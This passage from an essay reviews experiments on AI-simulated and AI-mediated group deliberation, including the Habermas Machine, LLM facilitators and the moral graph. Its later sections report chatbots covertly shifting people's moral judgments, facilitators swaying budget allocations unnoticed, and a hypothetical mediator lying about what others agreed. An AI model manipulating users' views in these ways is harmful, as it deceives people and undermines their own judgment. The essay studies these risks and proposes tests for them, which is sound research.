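Jang and colleagues then put the personas into groups of six for three rounds of discussion. Between 35% and 50% of them changed sides, and the transcripts looked like good deliberation, with agents responding to one another and giving reasons for both positions. But for five of the six models tested, groups ended up in nearly the same place in a control condition where each agent saw only its own earlier statements. On six of seven questions, it also made little difference whether a group began united on one side, united on the other, or evenly split. The agents drifted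 towards an endpoint that depended on the model and the question, which is what a memetic attractor would look like here.

Jang and colleagues also compared simulations with a real event, a 2017 South Korean panel that deliberated on whether to resume building two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. For each model, they built 498 agents from the records of real respondents to the first survey. The table gives the percentage in favour of resuming, among those who chose a side.

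| Stage | Real panel | GPT-6-luna | Qwen-3.8-flash | Range of all six models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any information | 57.0 | 69.5 | 89.0 | 28.7–89.0 |
| After reading about the issue | 59.3 | 63.3 | 61.4 | 34.0–63.3 |
| After discussion | 59.2 | 45.0 | 43.0 | 30.6–49.1 |

The real panel backed the reactors, while every model's agents finished with a majority against them. All six models correctly gave the panel's recommendation when asked directly, so the failure wasn't due to a lack of that information. It may be partly because the agents gave less weight to arguments from other participants. In every model, fewer agents switched sides when an argument was labelled as another participant's than when the same argument had no label. When the label said the agent had made the argument itself in its previous turn, 81 to 93% switched.

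Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, found a different distortion. Shao replayed 100 recorded group discussions of a logic puzzle, replacing each person with an agent that started from that person's initial answer. Among the 45 groups in which every person had spoken, 51.1% of the human discussions ended in complete agreement, compared with 85.2% of the replays with a DeepSeek model in chat mode and 95.6% in reasoning mode. Agreement did not indicate accuracy either, because when Shao reworded the puzzle so that the model couldn't recognize the famous version, 74% of the reasoning-mode groups agreed on a wrong answer.

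The result bears on Leike's plan to have simulated people discuss until they find a compromise, although it comes from a logic puzzle and not a moral question. If the simulated people all came to accept the birthday messages, a reader might infer that real people would too, even if the agents were just quicker to agree. Leike considered making simulated participants more willing to compromise than real people, and recognized that this would make the simulation less faithful.

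These experiments count strongly against using today's models to simulate a public, but less strongly against Leike's third step, which neither experiment tried. Leike proposed training a model on recordings of people deliberating, with a long account of each person's background. Jang and colleagues instead prompted ordinary models and gave their reactor agents only a respondent's age, sex, province, occupation and party. The agents had short written summaries and three rounds of discussion, while the real panel had a three-day session with experts and moderators.

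Anyone who does try it will need a harder test than matching the final result. The Shin-Kori panel's total hardly moved, so a program that ignored the discussion and repeated everyone's first answer would have been wrong by only 2.2 points, less than any of the six models. People may have switched sides in both directions, with the changes cancelling out, but the organizers didn't release individual answers from the later surveys, so nobody can check the agents against them person by person. A convincing test would use questions on which real deliberation changed many minds, and would require the model to predict who changed and why.

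Jang and colleagues suggest a more modest use of simulated discussions, which is to bring out arguments for people to consider. Their agents nearly doubled the number of distinct reasons they gave over the course of a discussion. Ruth might never have thought of the family with the letters, but she can judge for herself whether the example matters, even if it doesn't come from a faithful copy of anyone. However, the surveys contained opinions but no arguments, so the experiment couldn't establish whether real Koreans would have given the same reasons as the agents.

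### Authority without participants

Even a perfect prediction of a minipublic's decision might lack the authority of the decision itself. People accept a minipublic's decision partly because anyone could have been selected, and because the members had to listen to one another and could refuse to agree. Members also learn from taking part. If a model predicts that Ruth would have accepted the messages after hearing the widower, she still hasn't heard him or accepted anything, and even a correct prediction of her vote wouldn't give anyone the right to cast it for her.

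The political philosopher Cristina Lafont objects even to real minipublics when other citizens have to defer blindly to their conclusions. Deferring to a simulated minipublic is harder to justify, since no citizen has done the thinking. Leike granted that legitimacy was a major weakness of his proposal, because people don't really participate and most wouldn't understand the technology they were relying on.

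His best defence is that a company's content policy would otherwise have decided the widower's request, since nobody was going to convene citizens to discuss it. A simulated discussion that users can read and join is more open than that. People could also write their own background into the simulation and see whether the result changed. This is a good argument for small decisions, as long as they stay small. The danger is that officials who can get a simulated assembly in minutes for a few dollars will stop paying for real ones. Konya, Turan and colleagues (2023), in *Deliberative Technology for Alignment*, point to another way to save money, which is to use technology to consult actual people, as governments, companies and charities already do.

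A real public could also authorize the procedure. Citizens might decide which kinds of questions a simulation may settle, choose the voting rule, and review a sample of the simulation's decisions. The simulation's authority would then come from a decision real people made, much as a regulator's comes from a law, and they could withdraw that authority.

They would also need a way to appeal. A citizen who dislikes a real assembly's decision can question its members or campaign to have it reversed, but a hypothetical public has no members to question. As Leike pointed out, developers can read the transcript and correct the system if the simulation goes wrong, but there is nobody to blame. If the company that built it is blamed, it can answer that it only reported what the public would have wanted.

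The contest button is only a partial remedy. In Leike's sketch, a contested case may go to human reviewers when the simulated minipublic disagrees with the chatbot. If the two agree, the widower loses his appeal without any person looking at it. But the minipublic and the chatbot may run on the same model and make the same mistakes, so reviewers should also see a random sample of the cases where the two agree.

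Running such checks with thirty real minipublics, at \$300,000 each, would cost \$9 million. Even if all thirty reached the same decision as the simulation on randomly chosen questions, developers could be 95% confident only that the simulation errs less than about 9.5% of the time. That would still allow up to about 95,000 wrong decisions in a million contested replies.

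## What experiments with AI-mediated deliberation show

Checking a simulated public requires real people to deliberate, and an AI can take part in their discussion by summarizing, drafting, asking questions or moderating. This is called AI-mediated deliberation, and researchers have run several experiments on it since 2023. Most were meant to improve meetings or public consultation, but the experiments are also the closest thing to a trial of assisted reflection with human participants.

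Suppose the real Ruth and four other people meet online to decide whether a chatbot may write birthday messages in a dead mother's voice. An AI mediator collects their opinions and drafts a joint statement, and after an hour all five accept it. They may have thought harder than they would have alone, or they may be tired, impressed by the prose or unwilling to hold out. To tell these apart, an experiment would have to check four things:

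1. **Later endorsement:** Ruth still accepts the result some weeks afterwards, knowing how the mediator worked.
2. **Stability:** a different mediator, or the same arguments in another order, would have taken the group to much the same place.
3. **Minority views:** if only Ruth objects, the result records her objection, and nobody simply wore her down.
4. **Reasons:** people's views move when they hear a good argument and stay put when they hear a bad one that is equally well written.

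Protecting minority views can conflict with following good reasons, because a good argument should sometimes persuade people in the minority to change their minds. The experimenters therefore need to know why people changed sides as well as how many did. A group that shares a prejudice could also pass all four checks and still be wrong.

### How the Habermas Machine works

The best-known experiment comes from Google DeepMind. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, built a mediator they call the Habermas Machine, after the theorist Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would come to agree. It deals with each participant privately and then proposes something the whole group might accept. One question takes about 15 minutes:

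1. Each of about five people writes a private opinion, 65 words long on average.
2. The machine drafts several group statements. The participants rate and rank them, and the winner goes back to the group.
3. Each person privately writes a critique of the winner.
4. The machine uses the critiques to draft revised statements. The participants rank these too, and then choose between the best initial statement and the best revised one.

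The machine holds a simulated election before it shows anyone a statement. One language model writes 16 candidates. A second, smaller model reads each person's opinion and predicts how she would rank them. It does this by giving each candidate a score $r$ for each person, and the chance that she prefers candidate $i$ to candidate $j$ is

$P(i \succ j) = \dfrac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}}$,

so a lead of one point means a 73% chance.

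The machine then combines the predicted rankings using the Schulze method, a voting rule under which near-identical drafts don't split the vote. If one draft beats every other in head-to-head comparisons, it wins. Suppose two people would allow the birthday messages, two would ban them, and Ruth would allow them if the mother has consented and the girl knows that a computer wrote them. If only first choices counted, Ruth's conditions would come last. But if the other four all rank her conditions second, her conditions beat both "allow" and "ban" by three votes to two, so they win.

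*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans et al., 2026), a later paper on the same system, credits this simulated election with most of the machine's success at winning endorsement. The election is a small-scale search for drafts that people will approve of, so it could in principle favour drafts that they like more than they would on reflection. It also depends on a language model's guesses about each voter, which may be less accurate for people who don't naturally write standard English. Those people would then have less influence on the result without knowing it. Tessler, Evans and colleagues suggest showing participants the predictions so that they can correct them.

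### What it did to people's opinions

Tessler and colleagues compared the machine with human mediators by recruiting 75 groups of six and making one member of each group the mediator. These mediators were trained and could earn a generous bonus for each winning statement, but they weren't professionals. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. The machine's statements were longer, at about 126 words against 105, but participants still endorsed them more when the analysis controlled for length. A separate panel of 155 raters found them clearer and more informative, but no better at summarizing the opinions fairly or including the minority's view.

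The main experiments involved 1,692 people in 349 groups, recruited online in Britain. Participants preferred the revised statement to the initial one about two-thirds of the time. This might only reflect the effort they had put into critiquing the initial statement, so the researchers ran another 50 groups in which some revised statements ignored the critiques. Participants preferred the revised statements that used the critiques, which is some evidence that they were responding to content.

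The groups also became less divided. Each group's agreement score is the percentage of members on one side of an issue minus the percentage on the other, so a five-person group split three to two scores 20. Scores rose by about eight points on average. If one person in such a group joins the majority, its score rises by 40 points, so the average rise is roughly equivalent to one such switch in every five groups. In one set of groups, the share in complete agreement rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Participants said their own view had moved towards the group's in 30% of discussions and hadn't changed in 60%.

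In another 75 groups, people rated one another's written opinions with no mediator, and agreement didn't change. So merely reading other opinions didn't produce the shift, but this doesn't compare the machine with ordinary conversation, because these participants couldn't talk to each other either. The human mediators provide a better test of stability. When a human's statement beat the machine's, opinions converged by a similar amount, so the cause may be the private mediation and not anything special about the AI. But this analysis was exploratory, and groups that converged by similar amounts didn't necessarily converge on the same view.

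Minority views were fairly well represented in the statements. The researchers used numbers to place each opinion and statement on a line from agreement to disagreement. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average and had a weight of 0.29 in the initial statements, which rose to 0.36 after the critiques. But people's own opinions shifted towards the majority more often than towards the minority. The initial majority grew in 29 to 32% of discussions and the initial minority in 20 to 26%. Ruth's objection might therefore feature prominently in the statement while she moves towards the people she objected to. That is fine if they persuaded her, but the data don't show whether they did.

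### A citizens' assembly and larger crowds

In April and May 2023, 200 people chosen to represent the British population used the machine in three weekly sessions of an hour each. Every group discussed the same nine questions. If groups that never met all move in the same direction, the movement might reflect something in the arguments, and on five questions there was some evidence of this:

| Position | Support before | Support after |
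|---|---|---|
| Reduce the prison population | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% |

The evidence was weaker for the last three, and views on Brexit didn't change. A shared mediator could also have pushed every group the same way. Tessler and colleagues checked whether groups moved further when the machine's statements leaned to one side, and found no significant relationship. Their measure tracks only how far a text agrees or disagrees, so it would miss a mediator that kept that balance but mentioned the victims of crime less often than the cost of prisons. The assembly had no experts or fact-finding phase, and the machine can't check facts. If all five people believe something false about asylum seekers, it can produce a false statement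 that they endorse.

Participants rated their positions immediately before and after the discussions, so these results don't show whether anybody still held the new view a month later.

The machine has worked only with small groups, but its designers hope it will eventually help thousands of people deliberate. Tessler and Evans's team imagines 1,000 residents at 100 virtual tables of ten. The machine finds common ground at each table, then among clusters of ten tables, then among the ten clusters. This is an amplification tree with real people at the bottom, and it could lose minority views in much the same way as a tree of copies loses doubts. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a statement mentions an objection only if at least two of the ten contributors below raise it, and that people sit at random:

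| Residents who share the objection | Chance that the final statement mentions it |
|---|---|
| 20 (2%) | 0.5% |
| 50 (5%) | 66% |
| 100 (10%) | almost 100% |

The machine doesn't follow a rule this crude, and residents could read the statements at each level and complain about an omission. But a statement could be fair to each table and still leave out twenty people. In a crowd that isn't divided into tables, the search for endorsement might produce a short, bland statement that nobody minds.

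### Criticism of the aim

*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarizes an argument by Volpe that building a machine to maximize consensus may conflict with deliberation as Habermas understood it. On Volpe's reading, Habermas never said that people should steer a discussion towards agreement. Palomo Hernández adds that choosing the training data, voting rule and target already means taking a view on what deliberation is for.

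Tessler and colleagues reply that a statement can describe a disagreement, and that people may endorse it as the outcome of a fair process without sharing every opinion in it. This is a good answer to the charge that the machine's statements hide disagreement, but it also means that a high endorsement rating is weak evidence about anybody's values. All five people could endorse "We disagree about whether the dead can consent" without settling whether the widower may have his messages.

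Others object to the loss of human contact. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) calls the procedure "a very controlled form of deliberation", since participants can't speak to one another, and Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* argues that AI should strengthen the relationships on which democratic participation depends. Privacy lets Ruth say what she thinks without worrying how the others will look at her. But she can't ask the man who wants a ban what happened to him, and she has to trust the mediator's account of what the group believes.

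*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a survey in which people were less willing to join a deliberation if AI would facilitate it, especially if they were sceptical about AI. An AI-mediated assembly could therefore match the population by age and income but still leave out many of the people most likely to challenge the mediator.

### Live moderators

Newer language models are fast enough to join a live conversation. Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, had 879 people decide in groups of three how to divide a real donation budget of \$7,200 among nine charities. In each of three rounds, the members divided a share of the money among three charities, talked by text for five minutes, and divided it again. They knew that groups in closer agreement would have more influence on the payout.

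The researchers compared Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-5 mini as facilitators in one experiment with 204 participants. In the other, 675 participants had a facilitator that mainly summarized, a facilitator that monitored for problems such as premature agreement, or no facilitator. Facilitation didn't significantly increase agreement in either experiment, but participants consistently preferred having it.

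The apparent conflict with the Habermas Machine's results may come from a difference in comparison groups. Here, the groups without a facilitator could talk freely and had a financial reason to agree, while the Habermas Machine's comparison groups could only read. An AI may therefore help mainly when people can't otherwise talk to each other.

The facilitators also shifted some charities' shares of the money by up to 5.5 percentage points, even though the groups agreed no more than before. The prompt used to compare the three models asked only for help in reaching consensus, so a facilitator can affect the allocation without being told to favour a cause. The researchers found this effect in an exploratory analysis, so it needs confirming.

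Participants mostly said they preferred the AI facilitators because the discussion felt more inclusive, but neither the survey measures nor the transcripts showed more equal participation. Participants also reported more trust in the process in the same conditions where the facilitator was influencing the outcome. Satisfaction surveys are the cheapest way to evaluate a mediator, but in this experiment they would have been misleading about both inclusion and influence.

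Automated moderation doesn't always change the result. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (2026) describes a Finnish trial that randomly assigned people to deliberate with a human moderator, either in person or by video, or on an online platform without one. Opinions shifted similarly in all three groups, and this mostly held in a later trial in Nepal under harder technical conditions. This is the best evidence for stability among the human experiments, because participants reached similar views in quite different settings. However, the evidence is for a platform that runs the discussion, and may not extend to an AI that writes the group's conclusions.

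### AI partners in moral reasoning

An AI can also help before the group meets. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), participants prepared for a policy discussion either by reflecting with an AI or in one of two other ways. Overall opinion change was the same in all three conditions, but the discussion narrowed the gap between a group's most extreme members by 0.56 points in the AI condition and by 0.45 and 0.37 points in the other two.

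The researchers take the equal overall change as a sign that the AI didn't systematically steer people. That is a reasonable inference about the average, but an AI that pulled both extremes towards its own moderate view would narrow the gap without changing the average, which is the pattern they found. Good reflection might also produce this pattern. An experiment could distinguish the two by giving half the participants a helper that leans towards one side and checking whether their groups converge on a different view.

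*LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) reports two experiments, with 1,786 and 2,611 people, in which groups of four or five discussed AI in healthcare for ten minutes while a bot introduced arguments that nobody had raised. The bot broadened the range of arguments, even when participants knew it was an AI. Hearing more arguments gives people a better chance of finding a good one, though they still have to recognize it.

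People don't reliably discount an AI's advice when it comes without an argument. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) found that the chatbot influenced readers whether or not it gave an argument, as in the earlier experiments on moral advice.

The most worrying result on later endorsement comes from *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026). Fifty-three people rated moral scenarios, then discussed four of them with a chatbot instructed to shift their judgments and another four with a chatbot given no such instruction. The first chatbot made people stricter or more lenient, as instructed, and the second had no effect. The shifts were large, with standardized effects of 0.7 to 1.6 (researchers usually call 0.8 large), and two weeks later they had grown to between 1.0 and 2.1.

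Participants found the two chatbots equally convincing and didn't realize that one was trying to persuade them. The sample was only 53 people, and in the persuasion experiments with many thousands of people, most of the effect faded. But if the result replicates, waiting a few weeks isn't enough to distinguish reflection from manipulation.

The comparison with real deliberative polls in *DeliberationBench* also can't show that people followed reasons. A model that moves people in the same direction as a real deliberation might have given good arguments, or it might just be persuasive on the popular side. Movement in the opposite direction is grounds for suspicion about the model.

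### Asking people which values are wiser

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) tested the moral graph, which records which changes in values people consider wiser, in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* The participants were 500 Americans chosen to match the population by age, sex and politics. Each picked one of three questions someone might put to a chatbot: a Christian girl asks whether to have an abortion, a parent asks how to make a ten-year-old do his homework, or someone asks what weapons the rioters carried on January 6th.

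GPT-4 conducted the interviews. If a participant offered a slogan such as "Abortion is murder", it asked about choices they had made or someone they admired. In the end, 97% of participants had a description of a value, which they could edit.

GPT-4 also wrote the stories about people whose values changed, and each participant judged three of them. A new value counted as "wiser" if it made clear what had really mattered about the old one, or balanced it with something else that mattered. An arrow required a majority to agree.

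The whole process took about 15 minutes and produced 85 values and 100 arrows. Participants agreed, for instance, that it is wiser to help a user put her own understanding into words than to give her a list of viewpoints. Their verdict on the process was very favourable:

| Participants who | Share |
|---|---|
| Felt well represented | 89.1% |
| Thought their own value had ended up in a fair position | 89% |
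| Gained respect for other participants | 75.2% |
| Learned something about other people's values | 70.3% |

The ranking also reflected experience that a simple vote missed. It uses PageRank, the method that once ordered Google's search results, so a value scores highly if people consider it wiser than other highly ranked values. Among women who had considered an abortion, the most common value was "informed autonomy". As more judgments came in, this value rose to the top of the PageRank order but slipped slightly in a count of direct votes. The result is encouraging for minority views, though it concerns one value on one question.

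Klingefjord and colleagues also report that the graph contained only one small cycle, meaning a loop in which A is judged wiser than B, B than C, and C than A. This would be good evidence of a shared moral direction if the stories had described changes in both directions, but GPT-4 chose which changes to write about and presented each as a plausible gain in wisdom. If it usually proposed changes in one direction, the graph would have few cycles no matter how easily people accepted the stories.

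A small addition to the experiment could test this. Half the readers could see a story in which a mother stops giving her daughter lists of viewpoints and starts asking what she thinks. The other half could see the reverse, in which the mother stops asking and starts offering viewpoints because she realizes her daughter knows too little to decide. If both halves approved of the change they read about, the arrow would reflect the story rather than the values. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4's biases could affect the result and suggest using real people's accounts of how they changed.

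They hope that a superintelligent AI could one day add its own arrows to the graph, which people or weaker AI systems would check. The graph would then become a procedure for reflecting beyond what anyone now believes. This procedure would depend entirely on people being able to reject a bad change even when the AI describes it persuasively.

### When groups of models agree

Some researchers look for agreement among language models, without human participants. The discussions of Reddit disputes described earlier showed that agreement can depend on which model speaks first. It can also depend on how readily each model changes its verdict. When Sachdeva and van Nuenen had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash answer at the same time, the two agreed at once in 53.6% of cases, later in 29.0%, and never in 17.4%. GPT-4.1 changed its first verdict in six of 1,000 disputes, while Gemini changed its first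 verdict in 41.2%, so nearly all the late agreements came from Gemini switching to GPT-4.1's verdict.

GPT-4.1 was also more lenient than Gemini, clearing the person telling the story in about 80 to 85% of its first answers, compared with roughly half of Gemini's. A user who saw only the final agreement would have received something close to GPT-4.1's first answer, presented as the view of both models.

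Sachdeva and van Nuenen describe the pattern with a formula. Simplified, the score of a verdict $v$ for a given model is

$\text{score}(v) = \text{leaning}_v + \text{dispute}_v + \alpha \cdot s_v + \gamma \cdot n_v$,

where $s_v$ is 1 if the model gave that verdict last time and 0 otherwise, and $n_v$ is how often other models have given it. A large $\alpha$ makes a model stubborn and a large $\gamma$ makes it conform. The facts of the dispute enter the formula, but the quality of the arguments exchanged doesn't. This doesn't prove that arguments made no difference, since each verdict came with one. But someone who claims that the models reasoned their way to agreement would have to show that better arguments changed more verdicts.

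Other methods treat agreement as the goal. *Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning* (2025) pools several models' moral scores, gives more weight to models it estimates to be reliable, and adjusts those that keep departing from the consensus. This makes sense if those models are making random mistakes. But if one departs because it alone accounts for the risk that a child might think her dead mother is still writing to her, the method trains it to disregard that risk.

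In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, each model ended the discussion with a private reflection. Experiments with people could include the same step, because a view that someone gives up as soon as she is alone was probably a concession to the group.

### How the studies score

A dash means that none of the results described above bears on the criterion.

| Study | Later endorsement | Stability | Minority views | Reasons |
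|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tessler and colleagues, Habermas Machine | Not tested | Partly: human mediators produced similar convergence | Mostly kept in the text, though opinions drifted to the majority | Partly: people preferred statements that used their critiques |
| Parisi and colleagues, charity budget | Not tested | Poor: facilitators shifted some allocations | No improvement in equality of participation | Poor: felt inclusion didn't match measured inclusion |
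| *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation*, Finnish trial | – | Good: similar shifts in three settings | – | – |
| *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* | Not tested | Partly: same overall change in each condition | Unclear: extremes moved closer together | – |
| *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* | – | – | – | Partly: people had more arguments to consider |
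| *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* | Views lasted two weeks, but people didn't know the chatbot's aim | Poor: judgments followed the chatbot's instructions | – | – |
| Klingefjord and colleagues, moral graph | Not tested | Not tested: one model wrote all the stories | Partly: one value from experience rose | Unclear: no story argued the other way |
| Sachdeva and van Nuenen, models only | – | Poor: order and choice of model mattered | – | Unclear |

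Later endorsement has the least support in the table, although it is the criterion closest to what idealized reflection means. It is also expensive to test, because experimenters have to find the same people again and explain what the AI did.

Even good scores on every measure would not show that greater agreement reflected better judgment. Participants in the British assembly became more supportive of sending fewer people to prison. Whether that was an improvement depends on what prison does and on how much weight punishment deserves. An experimenter could check whether participants understood the effects of prison better by giving them a factual test before and after deliberation. There is no answer key for how much weight punishment deserves, so the experimenter would have to rely on signs such as whether participants can state the opposing case better than before.

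The experiments are also short and mostly about policy, on which people can change their opinions without changing their values. Many people took years to change their minds about slavery or the treatment of animals, and some did so after meeting those who suffered. A procedure that works in an hour-long discussion of wages might not help with moral questions like these, or might do harm that takes years to appear.

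Finally, nearly all of these mediators were meant to help. In a serious test, researchers would secretly instruct some mediators to favour one side and see whether the groups noticed, whether their conclusions changed, and whether a second mediator could repair the damage. The experiment with 53 people did the first part of this for private conversations, and the participants didn't notice. A private mediator like the Habermas Machine could also falsely tell Ruth that the other four had already accepted the messages, and she couldn't check with them.

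Defenders of small experiments can answer that a short trial is useful because it can show that a procedure is unsafe to trust with people's values, even though it can't show that one is safe. Five minutes of talk about charities cast doubt on the ideas that a facilitator with no stated preference doesn't influence the outcome and that people can sense whether a discussion was fair. A developer may fix the fault in the next model, but that model then has to pass the same test.

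This is right about large faults, but small ones are much harder to detect and matter more in a long reflection. Suppose opinions on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 25, and an experimenter wants an 80% chance of detecting a mediator's slant by comparing two randomly assigned sets of people. Detecting a five-point slant takes about 400 people in each set. Detecting a half-point slant takes about 39,000, and more if people deliberate in groups and influence one another. Yet if a half-point slant added up over forty sessions, it would move Ruth by 20 points.
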